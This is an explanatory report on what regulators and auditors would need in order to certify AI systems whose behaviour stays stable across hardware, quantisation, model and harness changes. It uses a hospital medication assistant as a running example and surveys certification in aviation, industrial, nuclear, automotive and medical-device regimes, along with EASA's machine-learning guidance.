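# Certifying AI systems: what regulators and auditors would need to verify behaviour that stays stable across architectures

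## What certifying an AI system means, and what can change after the test

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a defined system meets defined requirements. Aircraft, pacemakers and nuclear reactor protection systems need this kind of approval before use, and the approval covers one fixed design. The European Union's AI Act extends the idea to AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

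An AI system rarely stays as it was on the day of the test. The company running it may move it to different chips, compress it, swap in a newer model or connect it to new tools, and its users may not notice. A regulator or auditor therefore has to check that the tested system is safe and also work out how much of that finding will still hold for the system people are using next month.

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant, built on a large language model (software that generates text), to answer staff questions about medication. The developer claims that it answers with a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 in-scope requests, meaning requests of the kind it was built for. Even this demanding limit would allow one dangerous dose every five days on average at a hospital sending 2,000 such requests a day. The hospital has good reason to want someone other than the developer to check the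 claim.

### The words for checking, and who relies on each

Evaluation is the broadest term. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, uses it for any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is evaluation by a procedure strict enough for somebody else to repeat. Running the hospital assistant on a stored set of requests and counting the dangerous doses is a test. Interviewing nurses about how they use its answers is a looser form of evaluation.

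Engineers usually distinguish verification from validation. Verifying a system means comparing it with its written specification, while validating it means checking that it does the job its users need done. SEBoK, a systems-engineering reference work, summarises verification as "the system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation as "the right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*).

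Suppose the specification for the hospital assistant lists a maximum dose for every drug but omits that some maximums are lower for patients with failing kidneys. The assistant could pass verification by respecting every listed limit and still recommend doses that would poison patients on the renal ward. Validation should catch this, but only if the person doing it knows the ward. NIST says more generally that validation, unlike verification, requires insight into the system's user.

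Not everyone uses the two words this way. A US government definition in NIST's *independent verification & validation (IV&V)* nearly reverses them. There, verifying means confirming that the requirements are correctly defined, and validating means confirming that the system implements them. The AI Act uses "validation data" in a different sense, for data that helps developers tune a model. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comment, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on what testing, evaluation, verification and validation should mean for AI. An auditor who reads "validated" in a developer's file should find out what the developer meant by it.

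An audit is an independent party's examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for auditing the most advanced developers. It proposes that auditors examine much more than the model, including information security and the systems a company uses only internally. (It uses "verification" in a third sense, to mean confirming that any specific claim is true.) An audit ends in a report that gives reasons and a stated degree of confidence.

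IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the international standard definition of certification as a "third-party attestation", meaning an outsider's statement that the requirements have been shown to be met. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the standard's caution that this statement doesn't by itself provide any legal guarantee. In computer security, "attestation" has the narrower meaning of a signed statement from hardware or software about what code and weights it is running, and later sections use the word in that sense.

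"Third-party" here has the strict meaning defined in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). A check by the supplier is first-party, a check by someone with a user's interest in the product is second-party, and only a check by a body independent of both is third-party. If a consultant audits the hospital assistant under the developer's control, the check is still first-party, even if the consultant works for another company.

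Evaluations, audits and certificates serve different people. Evaluations are mainly for the teams building the system, who want to catch problems before users do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this use from the company's own practice. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers, investors, policymakers and business customers to rely on audits, because those groups can't see the confidential details and often couldn't interpret them. A certificate suits readers with even less time, such as the hospital's purchasing officer or a market inspector who needs to know whether the product may be sold.

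### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection in a network, and training adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

When a nurse types a question, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the weights. Out comes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, then

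*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. The same question can therefore get different answers on two runs.

A change to an AI system can make a rare error much more common while barely affecting how often the system is right. In a simplified case, the assistant has written "give" and only two continuations are possible, "5 mg" (right) and "50 mg" (dangerous), each counted as one token. The dangerous one comes up 1 time in 10,000 if its logit is about 9.2 below the other. If a later change to the system narrows that gap by 0.1, the dangerous answer becomes about 10% more frequent. If the gap narrows by a full point, the rate rises to roughly 1 in 3,700, well over the developer's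 limit. The assistant still gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, so someone trying it out for an afternoon would not notice a difference.

Operators can also turn the randomness off, so that the system always chooses the top-scoring token. In this simplified example, "50 mg" would then never appear. But when two tokens score almost equally, a tiny numerical difference can decide which one is chosen. Each chosen token feeds into the next calculation, so the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

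Most working products wrap the model in a harness, which is the additional software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a budget. The hospital's harness might instruct the model to answer only medication questions, let it search a drug database, and stop it after ten searches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software "scaffolding", while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Here "harness" covers both. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, is testing the model and the harness together.

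### What can change after the test

"Architecture" usually refers to a model's internal design. For certification, it helps to define it more broadly as whatever computes the behaviour, and to divide that into three layers.

The bottom layer consists of the chips and the serving software, which queues requests and feeds them to the chips. A common change at this layer is a move to a new chip family. The hospital's cloud provider normally runs the assistant on one chip family and uses another when the first is busy. The weights are the same on both, but the two families may round their arithmetic differently.

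The middle layer is the model itself, its design and its weights. One routine change here is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and costs less to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so nearly every weight changes slightly. The hospital's developer offers one quantised version for busy periods. It also plans a much bigger change, a successor model with a different internal design. Most leading models today share the same basic design, the transformer, but even a successor that kept its predecessor's design would have new weights throughout, and there is no reason to expect it to make its rare mistakes in the same places.

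The top layer is the harness, where someone might connect a tool that looks up a patient's kidney function or rewrite two lines of the instructions. Such edits look minor and can be hard to trace. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see a benchmark score move by a few percentage points after working on a harness and "have no idea why it changed".

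A configuration is the exact combination that was tested: weights, number format, software versions, chips, settings and surrounding tools. The hospital has two chip families and three models (the current one, its quantised version and the successor), which makes six configurations even if the harness never changes. Ten harness updates in a year would bring that to sixty or more. Engineers test the layers of many machines separately and add up the results, but NIST warns that this is often hard for AI systems, because a model's behaviour is difficult to predict and the parts interact.

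The changes also come quickly. Anthropic reports that teams with good tests can upgrade to a new model in days. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

### Three grades of "the same"

The strictest standard for carrying a finding over to a changed system is bitwise reproducibility, which means getting exactly the same numbers when a computation is run again. The operator has to fix the random draws as well as everything else. Checking the result is easy because it only requires comparing two files, but getting identical numbers across two chip families is difficult.

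A looser standard is behavioural equivalence. Two configurations may answer a particular request differently, but their overall difference on a stated measure must stay within a margin fixed beforehand. For a text generator, it is natural to compare output distributions, meaning how probable each possible answer is. One strong version of the standard requires that, for any set of answers, the two configurations' probabilities of producing an answer from that set differ by at most a small number *δ*.

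The last standard covers only the safety property. In the hospital example, the new configuration meets it if it also gives a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 in-scope requests, even if the wording, length and tone of its answers have changed.

Meeting a stricter one of these grades does not make a system safer. Bitwise reproducibility shows only that a copy matches the original, including any dangerous behaviour. If the assistant confuses two similar drug names and recommends ten times the proper dose, a perfect rerun will recommend the same overdose. But if someone has already shown the original to be safe, that finding also applies to a copy that computes the same thing, bit for bit, under the same conditions, so the copy does not need to be retested.

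Safety also doesn't require bit-for-bit identical output. "5 mg every eight hours" and "5 mg three times a day, evenly spaced" describe the same treatment in different words. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome, which for a flight-booking agent is whether the reservation exists in the database. A successor model might stay under the dose limit without ever producing the same sentence as the old one.

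Behavioural equivalence falls between the two, and its usefulness depends on the size of the margin. Under the strong rule above, the new rate of dangerous doses can exceed the old rate by at most *δ*. Say the tested assistant had a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half of what the claim allows. A margin of one percentage point would permit a new rate of about 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit. To guarantee the hospital's claim, *δ* would have to be below 1 in 20,000. So a quantised version scoring within a point of the original on a general benchmark is very little evidence about failures this rare.

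An assistant that replied "ask the pharmacist" to every question would fully satisfy the safety property, but the hospital would have no reason to buy it. A sensible certificate would therefore also have to require some minimum of usefulness.

### A term the law does not have

In this report, behaviour is architecture-stable if a stated safety property still holds when a named layer of the architecture changes. This is not an established legal term. A claim of stability needs to specify both the property and the layer for anyone to check it. The hospital assistant, for example, could be stable across its two chip families but unstable under quantisation, so the hospital could not check a claim that it is simply "stable".

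European law comes close to requiring stable behaviour. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This duty starts to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. The phrase does not specify how consistent a system must be, or across which changes. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also identify shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

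A closer match is "substantial modification", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines in two parts. The change must not have been foreseen in the initial conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements), and it must either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. An unplanned switch of chips at the hospital leaves the purpose the same, so it counts only if it affects compliance, and nobody can know that without testing the assistant on the new chips. The definition therefore assumes that someone already knows whether the assistant's behaviour stays stable across architectures.

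It also gives the developer a reason to plan ahead, because a change foreseen in the initial assessment falls outside the definition. The second chip family and the quantised version already exist, so an assessor can test them before the assistant goes into use. The successor doesn't exist yet, so for now an assessor could only write down which tests it will have to pass.

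## How aircraft, medical devices and industrial plant are certified

Regulators were approving software for aircraft, reactors and medical devices decades before large language models existed. Their methods differ in detail, but in each field they first assess the harm a failure could cause, and they require more evidence when that harm is greater. Aviation's method is among the most thoroughly documented.

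### From a hazard to a number

Aviation engineers start with the whole aircraft, then move on to its software. They list what the aircraft has to do, such as brake or display its altitude, and work out what would happen if each function stopped, malfunctioned or activated at the wrong time. Following the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), they put each possible failure into one of five classes. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen and, later, how much checking the software gets.

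| Class of failure | What it could do | Allowed rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Kill several people, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Kill or seriously injure a few people, or overwhelm the crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly reduce safety margins | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
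| Minor | Slightly reduce safety margins | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience people | no limit | E | 0 |

The strictest limit allows one failure in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all the systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and allowed each an equal share of that limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

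The number therefore rests on very round assumptions. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) sets out another common derivation, which assumes a fleet of a hundred aircraft, although recent types have production runs in the thousands. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe, but it warns that meeting the number isn't enough. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, so a designer can't rely on one highly reliable sensor.

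Nobody can show a rate this low by testing the finished system from the outside, as Johnson and Butler noted in *Design for Validation* (1991). For physical parts, engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often the whole system will fail. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Even separate teams writing their own versions tend to make similar mistakes, so multiplying the probabilities would underestimate how often the versions fail together.

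### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

Aviation gets around this with DO-178C, an industry guideline that US and European regulators accept as a way to get airborne software approved. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Each level has a list of objectives, and the developer chooses how to meet them. Typical objectives, listed in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), are that the requirements are verifiable and the algorithms are accurate. The totals in the table above come from Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools.

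The table's rate of less than one failure in a billion hours applies to an aircraft function, not to Level A software. DO-178C gives no failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's warning that reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

Rushby calls this a conundrum because the aircraft needs a low failure rate, but the objectives are all about correctness, and it isn't obvious how checking correctness more thoroughly lowers the failure rate. One answer he finds promising is that extra checking makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults at all, in which case it would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran.

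The approach seems to work. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not blamed any crash in passenger service on a software error. But he partly credits factors outside the guideline, including scrupulous accident investigations, experienced companies and the industry's slow pace of change, so a young industry that adopted DO-178C could not count on the same record.

### Following one requirement into the code

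Suppose an aircraft's spoilers, the wing panels that help it slow down after landing, should deploy when the pilot has armed them and sensors detect weight on at least one of the two main landing-gear legs. At the higher levels, developers have to trace this requirement into more detailed software requirements, then into particular lines of code and the tests that check them. This reveals any requirements that nobody implemented. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find code that no requirement calls for.

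The tests have to come from the requirements, because an engineer who wrote them by reading the code might mistake the code's errors for correct behaviour. Tests based on requirements can still miss code that does something no requirement mentions, so developers also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the grades of coverage. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change a decision's outcome on its own.

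The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means the spoilers are armed, B means there is weight on the left leg, and C means there is weight on the right leg. These four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | A: armed | B: left leg | C: right leg | Spoilers deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

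Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B's rule, but a faulty program that ignored the landing gear would pass both.

Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but the number doubles with each extra input. The minimum for MC/DC is usually just one more test than the number of inputs. Hayhurst and colleagues report that real Level A software has contained expressions with more than 36 conditions. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 independent inputs would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

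But the aircraft runs machine code that a compiler produced from the programmer's source code, and the compiler may have added instructions that aren't in the source. At Level A, developers have to do extra verification of any machine code they can't trace back to the source. DO-178C also calls for testing on the target computer, the one that will fly, because some timing and memory errors show up only there. This is aviation's closest equivalent to testing the hospital's medication assistant on both of its chip families.

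For many objectives, someone other than the author must do the verification. By Rapita Systems' count, this applies to nearly half of the objectives at Level A but only a few at Level D. The verifier may work for the same company as the author, so in conformity assessment terms this is still a first-party check. The FAA oversees the process, but engineers employed by the manufacturer and approved by the FAA do much of the day-to-day work. Rushby admits that this looks like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that these engineers know the system better than FAA staff do, and that there are more of them.

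### Industrial plant and nuclear reactors

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), which have failure rates attached, unlike DO-178C's software levels. The rates apply to the whole safety function, hardware and software together.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or all the time |
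|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

On its own, the hospital assistant would not meet even SIL 1. Its limit of 1 dangerous dose in 10,000 requests matches the middle column's figure for SIL 4, the strictest level, but that column is for functions needed no more than about once a year. At 2,000 requests a day, the limit permits about 0.008 dangerous answers an hour, more than 800 times what SIL 1 allows. An assessor could give credit for a pharmacist who catches bad doses, since that is a separate safeguard.

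Engineers disagree about whether software should be given failure rates. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, while DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates because its drafters didn't trust the available methods. Daniels and Tudor side with DO-178C. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020. I read the example as showing that a good record supports only claims about conditions like those in which it was made, not that statistics are useless.

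Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for two kinds of evidence about software, so that each can make up for weaknesses in the other. The supplier demonstrates "production excellence" by showing that it followed good standards from the specification through to the final tests. For "independent confidence-building measures", a team with no stake in the supplier's work runs its own code analysis and tests on the finished software.

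In the early 1990s, independent teams analysed the code of the computerised reactor protection system at the Sizewell B power station in England and checked that the machine code matched the source. The safety claim was still only about one failure in 10,000 demands, the same figure as the hospital developer's. The station also has a second protection system that doesn't depend on software.

### Cars and medical devices

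ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. It grades hazards from A to D according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. In some respects it goes further than DO-178C, the aviation software standard. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) notes that ISO 26262 recommends tracing requirements to source code, which DO-178C doesn't require at its Level D.

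IEC 62304 covers the software in medical devices, and sorts it into three classes according to whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury, or death or serious injury. It sets no failure rate. It has a category called "software of unknown provenance" for components that the manufacturer didn't develop under the standard. If the hospital assistant counted as a medical device, a language model bought from another company would probably belong in that category. The manufacturer would have to record the model's exact version, specify what it needs the model to do, and review the supplier's published list of known faults, if there was one.

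### What happens when something changes

All these regimes depend on configuration control. Developers give each requirement, source file and test an identifier and a version, and nobody may change an approved item without recording the change. Otherwise, an inspector couldn't tell whether the software on the aircraft is the version that passed.

When someone proposes a change, engineers carry out an impact analysis to find out which existing evidence still holds. The FAA treats this as the minimum for any modification to a certified aircraft. The result may be a short statement that the existing safety assessment still applies, or a plan for substantial new work. IEC 61508 also requires an impact analysis, and at its two highest safety integrity levels it strongly recommends validating the complete system again.

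A new processor counts as a change even if no one touches the source code. The requirements and code reviews may remain valid, but developers have to repeat the work that depended on the old processor, including the tests on the target computer. New operating conditions can be just as dangerous. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path, which made a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch.

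| Regime | Unit approved | Main evidence | Independence | Treatment of change | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (DO-178C) | Whole aircraft or engine type, including its software | Safety analysis, traced requirements, tests and coverage | Separate verifier for many objectives; regulator oversees | Impact analysis, then new evidence where needed | Regulator can ground the fleet or revoke the certificate |
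| Industrial plant (IEC 61508) | Safety function, or a component for one | Failure calculations and evidence of sound development | Grows with the level, up to a separate organisation | Impact analysis and renewed verification | Certifier can withdraw its certificate; safety regulator can stop the plant |
| Nuclear (UK) | Safety system, within the plant's safety case | Production excellence plus independent checks | Team independent of the supplier | Review in proportion to the risk | Regulator can order a shutdown |
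| Cars (ISO 26262) | Vehicle system; the law approves vehicles separately | Hazard analysis, traced requirements and tests | Grows with the hazard grade | Impact analysis and repeated safety work | None in the standard; regulators can order recalls |
| Medical devices (IEC 62304) | Device, including its software | Risk file, development records and tests | Little in the standard; outside review depends on the device | Change analysis and repeated tests | Regulator or certifier can withdraw approval |

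### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Daniels and Tudor point out that the software met its requirements. Checking the code against those requirements, however carefully, would not have revealed the problem. Holloway and Graydon (2018) had already pointed out in *Explicate '78*, a study for the FAA, that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements it receives.

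The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond quickly. Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would cope with the other alerts that the same sensor fault would set off. If Boeing had rated the failure "catastrophic", the rule against single failures would have barred it from relying on one sensor.

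The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and found signs of undue pressure on those employees. During development, Boeing had also increased the amount MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to the US transport department's inspector general, key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change.

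The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and the revised software compares two sensors before it acts. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act for it, introduced penalties for pressuring those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements another part of the law, on documenting failures and the time pilots take to respond. Applicants should now check that a crew will recognise a warning and can act on it in time. A developer who assumes that a tired nurse will spot a tenfold overdose needs the same kind of evidence.

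### The assumptions that learned software breaks

These regimes expect developers to write down what the software should do and then write code that does it. A language model's behaviour comes instead from training, which adjusts billions of weights, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "reduce the dose for failing kidneys". *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that DO-178C's traceability objectives are unachievable for a learned model.

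Structural coverage of a neural network is achievable but means very little, because the network does much the same arithmetic for every input and only the numbers differ. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test can produce 100% coverage. One question about paracetamol could exercise nearly all the code the hospital assistant will ever use without revealing anything about how it handles morphine.

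DO-178C allows a program to read data files, but the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. This is reasonable for a short file, such as a table of maximum doses. A network's weights could also be treated as a data file, but Dmitriev and colleagues say this verification is impossible for a large network.

They do find a way to certify a network at Level D, provided that it stops learning before it goes into use. The method works largely because the most troublesome objectives don't apply at that level, so it offers no route to Level A. More encouragingly, they find that planning, configuration control and quality assurance work for learned software at any level. Aviation and medical regulators have since started writing rules specifically for machine learning.

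Rushby's answer to the conundrum doesn't apply here either, because it depends on the possibility that a program has no dangerous faults. The hospital's developer claims only that dangerous doses will be rare. More evidence of careful development can't turn that into a claim of perfection, so an auditor has to assess the failure rate directly.

The pace of change is also a difficulty. Rushby observes that new generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart, which gives a slow, consensus-based process time to keep up. But the hospital assistant could go through sixty configurations in a year.

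## How safety regulators have adapted their rules to machine learning

Nobody can trace a neural network's weights back to individual requirements, so regulators look for other evidence. They ask whether the developer described the operating conditions precisely, chose data that represent those conditions, tested the model on examples it hadn't seen, and checked that it behaves the same way on the computer that will run it. Aviation regulators have worked out these steps in the most detail, while medical-device regulators have done more to address later changes to the model.

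### Europe's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, so applicants can see from it what they will probably have to show.

In a summary for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much people hand over to them. At Level 0, the system analyses information in the background and is not linked to any decision. At Level 1, it helps a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person watches and can override it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The hospital's medication assistant would be at Level 1, because the nurse decides whether to give the dose.

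EASA rates the harm a failure could do separately from these levels, using aviation's existing scale from A to E. For now, it will accept supervised learning (training on examples labelled with the right answer) only for components rated C or lower. It limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, to components rated D. These limits rule out learned components whose failure could directly kill people.

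### From operating conditions to a trained model

Engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and the matching tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. A concrete system, such as a camera that finds the runway during landing, makes the steps easier to follow.

The applicant first describes the conditions in which the model must work, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For the camera, the parameters might include visibility, distance from the runway, the angle of the sun and blur from vibration. Each parameter gets a range, which can depend on other parameters, so the permitted distance might shrink as visibility gets worse. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft, EASA calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer can't trace an output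 to a rule, but can check that the input was within the declared limits.

Much then depends on getting those limits right. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that developers have no further guidance on how to define them, and proposes a method.

The next step is to set requirements for the data, including their origin, accuracy, labelling and coverage of the operating conditions. The applicant divides the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set for the final check. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. If the model fails the final check and the developer revises it, the old test set may no longer count as independent, and the developer may have to collect a new one.

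Before training starts, the applicant also records the type of model, the training software and hardware, and the performance it expects. EASA wants a "generalisation bound" too, which is a guaranteed limit on how much worse the model will do on new data than on its training data. One classic bound says that, with probability greater than 1 − *δ*,

gap < √( [*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *N* )

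where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how complicated a pattern this family of models can fit. If *d* is a million and the developer has 10 million examples, the bound at 99% confidence is about 0.55. A model with no errors in training could then be wrong more than half the time in service, so the guarantee is nearly worthless. Getting the gap down to one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests deriving bounds from a large test set instead.

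After training, the applicant runs the test set and checks two further properties. Stability means small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't disrupt the output. Robustness means the model copes with adverse conditions, such as fog, and with inputs designed to fool it. The tests also have to cover every pair of operating parameters. With 20 parameters divided into five ranges each, that makes 4,750 combinations, compared with about 95 trillion for all 20 parameters together. But the tests could still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

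### From the trained model to the one that flies

Engineers usually train a network in a data centre, but the aircraft has to run it on a much smaller computer. EASA calls the version on the aircraft the inference model, and doesn't assume that it behaves like the trained model. Of the existing guidance, EASA's rules for converting one into the other come closest to requiring stability across hardware.

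The applicant first freezes the model, which turns its weights into constants and removes the parts used only for training. The applicant then converts the model to a format the target computer can read, and may optimise it, for example by switching to simpler fixed-point arithmetic. Finally, the applicant compiles the model into software or builds it into a chip. Any of these steps could slightly change the model's numerical values.

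The applicant therefore has to fix tolerances for how far the two models' outputs may differ. It must then:

- identify every conversion and optimisation, and confirm that the model's behaviour stays within the tolerances;
- assess any differences between the training and target platforms, including their mathematical libraries;
- run the test set again on the inference model, explain any change in the results, and repeat the stability and robustness checks.

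The applicant can skip the platform comparison if it verifies all the model's properties on the target computer itself.

EASA is stricter about optimisations that change the model's behaviour. It gives quantisation and pruning (removing some of the network's connections) as possible examples. The applicant has to deal with these during the learning phase, before the main verification, so that the verification covers their effects.

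In effect, EASA is asking for behavioural equivalence but leaving the applicant to set the tolerance. This would be difficult for the hospital assistant's developer. In the simplified example where "5 mg" competes with "50 mg", suppose the developer lets each logit differ by up to 0.1 between the two chip families. The gap between the two answers could then narrow by 0.2, making the dangerous one about 22% more frequent. A rate of 1 in 20,000 would rise to about 1 in 16,400 and stay within the limit, but a rate of 1 in 11,000 would rise to about 1 in 9,000 and exceed it. The developer would need to derive the tolerance from the safety limit and from how close the first configuration already was to that limit.

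EASA also expects to need specific guidance for graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large language models. It says its existing hardware guidance doesn't account for some of their peculiarities, including "non-deterministic pipelining", which means that the order in which operations run can vary.

### How far the aviation rules have got

EASA is gradually turning its concept paper into regulation. In November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications meant to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and leaves reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each area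 of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3. According to mefby, the draft extends to large language models and allows off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any job, as beyond what anyone can currently certify.

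Industry is writing its own standard in parallel. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing it together, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limited the first issue to supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and to components rated C or lower. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The target date has since slipped from June 2026 to 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft.

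The United States has a plan but no comparable set of detailed objectives. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, commits the agency to use existing aviation rules where they are adequate, start with low-risk uses of AI, and adopt industry standards where appropriate. It also treats AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", so that responsibility stays with the designer.

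| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, not binding | Supervised and some unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
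| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, frozen before use, rated C or lower |
| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024, not binding | Principles and plans for research and guidance |

There appears to be no public record of EASA or the FAA approving a neural network for a safety-related function on an aircraft by early December 2026. Daedalean, a company that helped EASA develop its approach, applied in December 2021 for approval of a camera system that spots other aircraft, and hoped for certification in 2023. In mid-2025 its representative Bas Gouverneur told *Vertical* journalist Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both agencies. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that runway-overrun warnings and traffic detection would probably be certified first.

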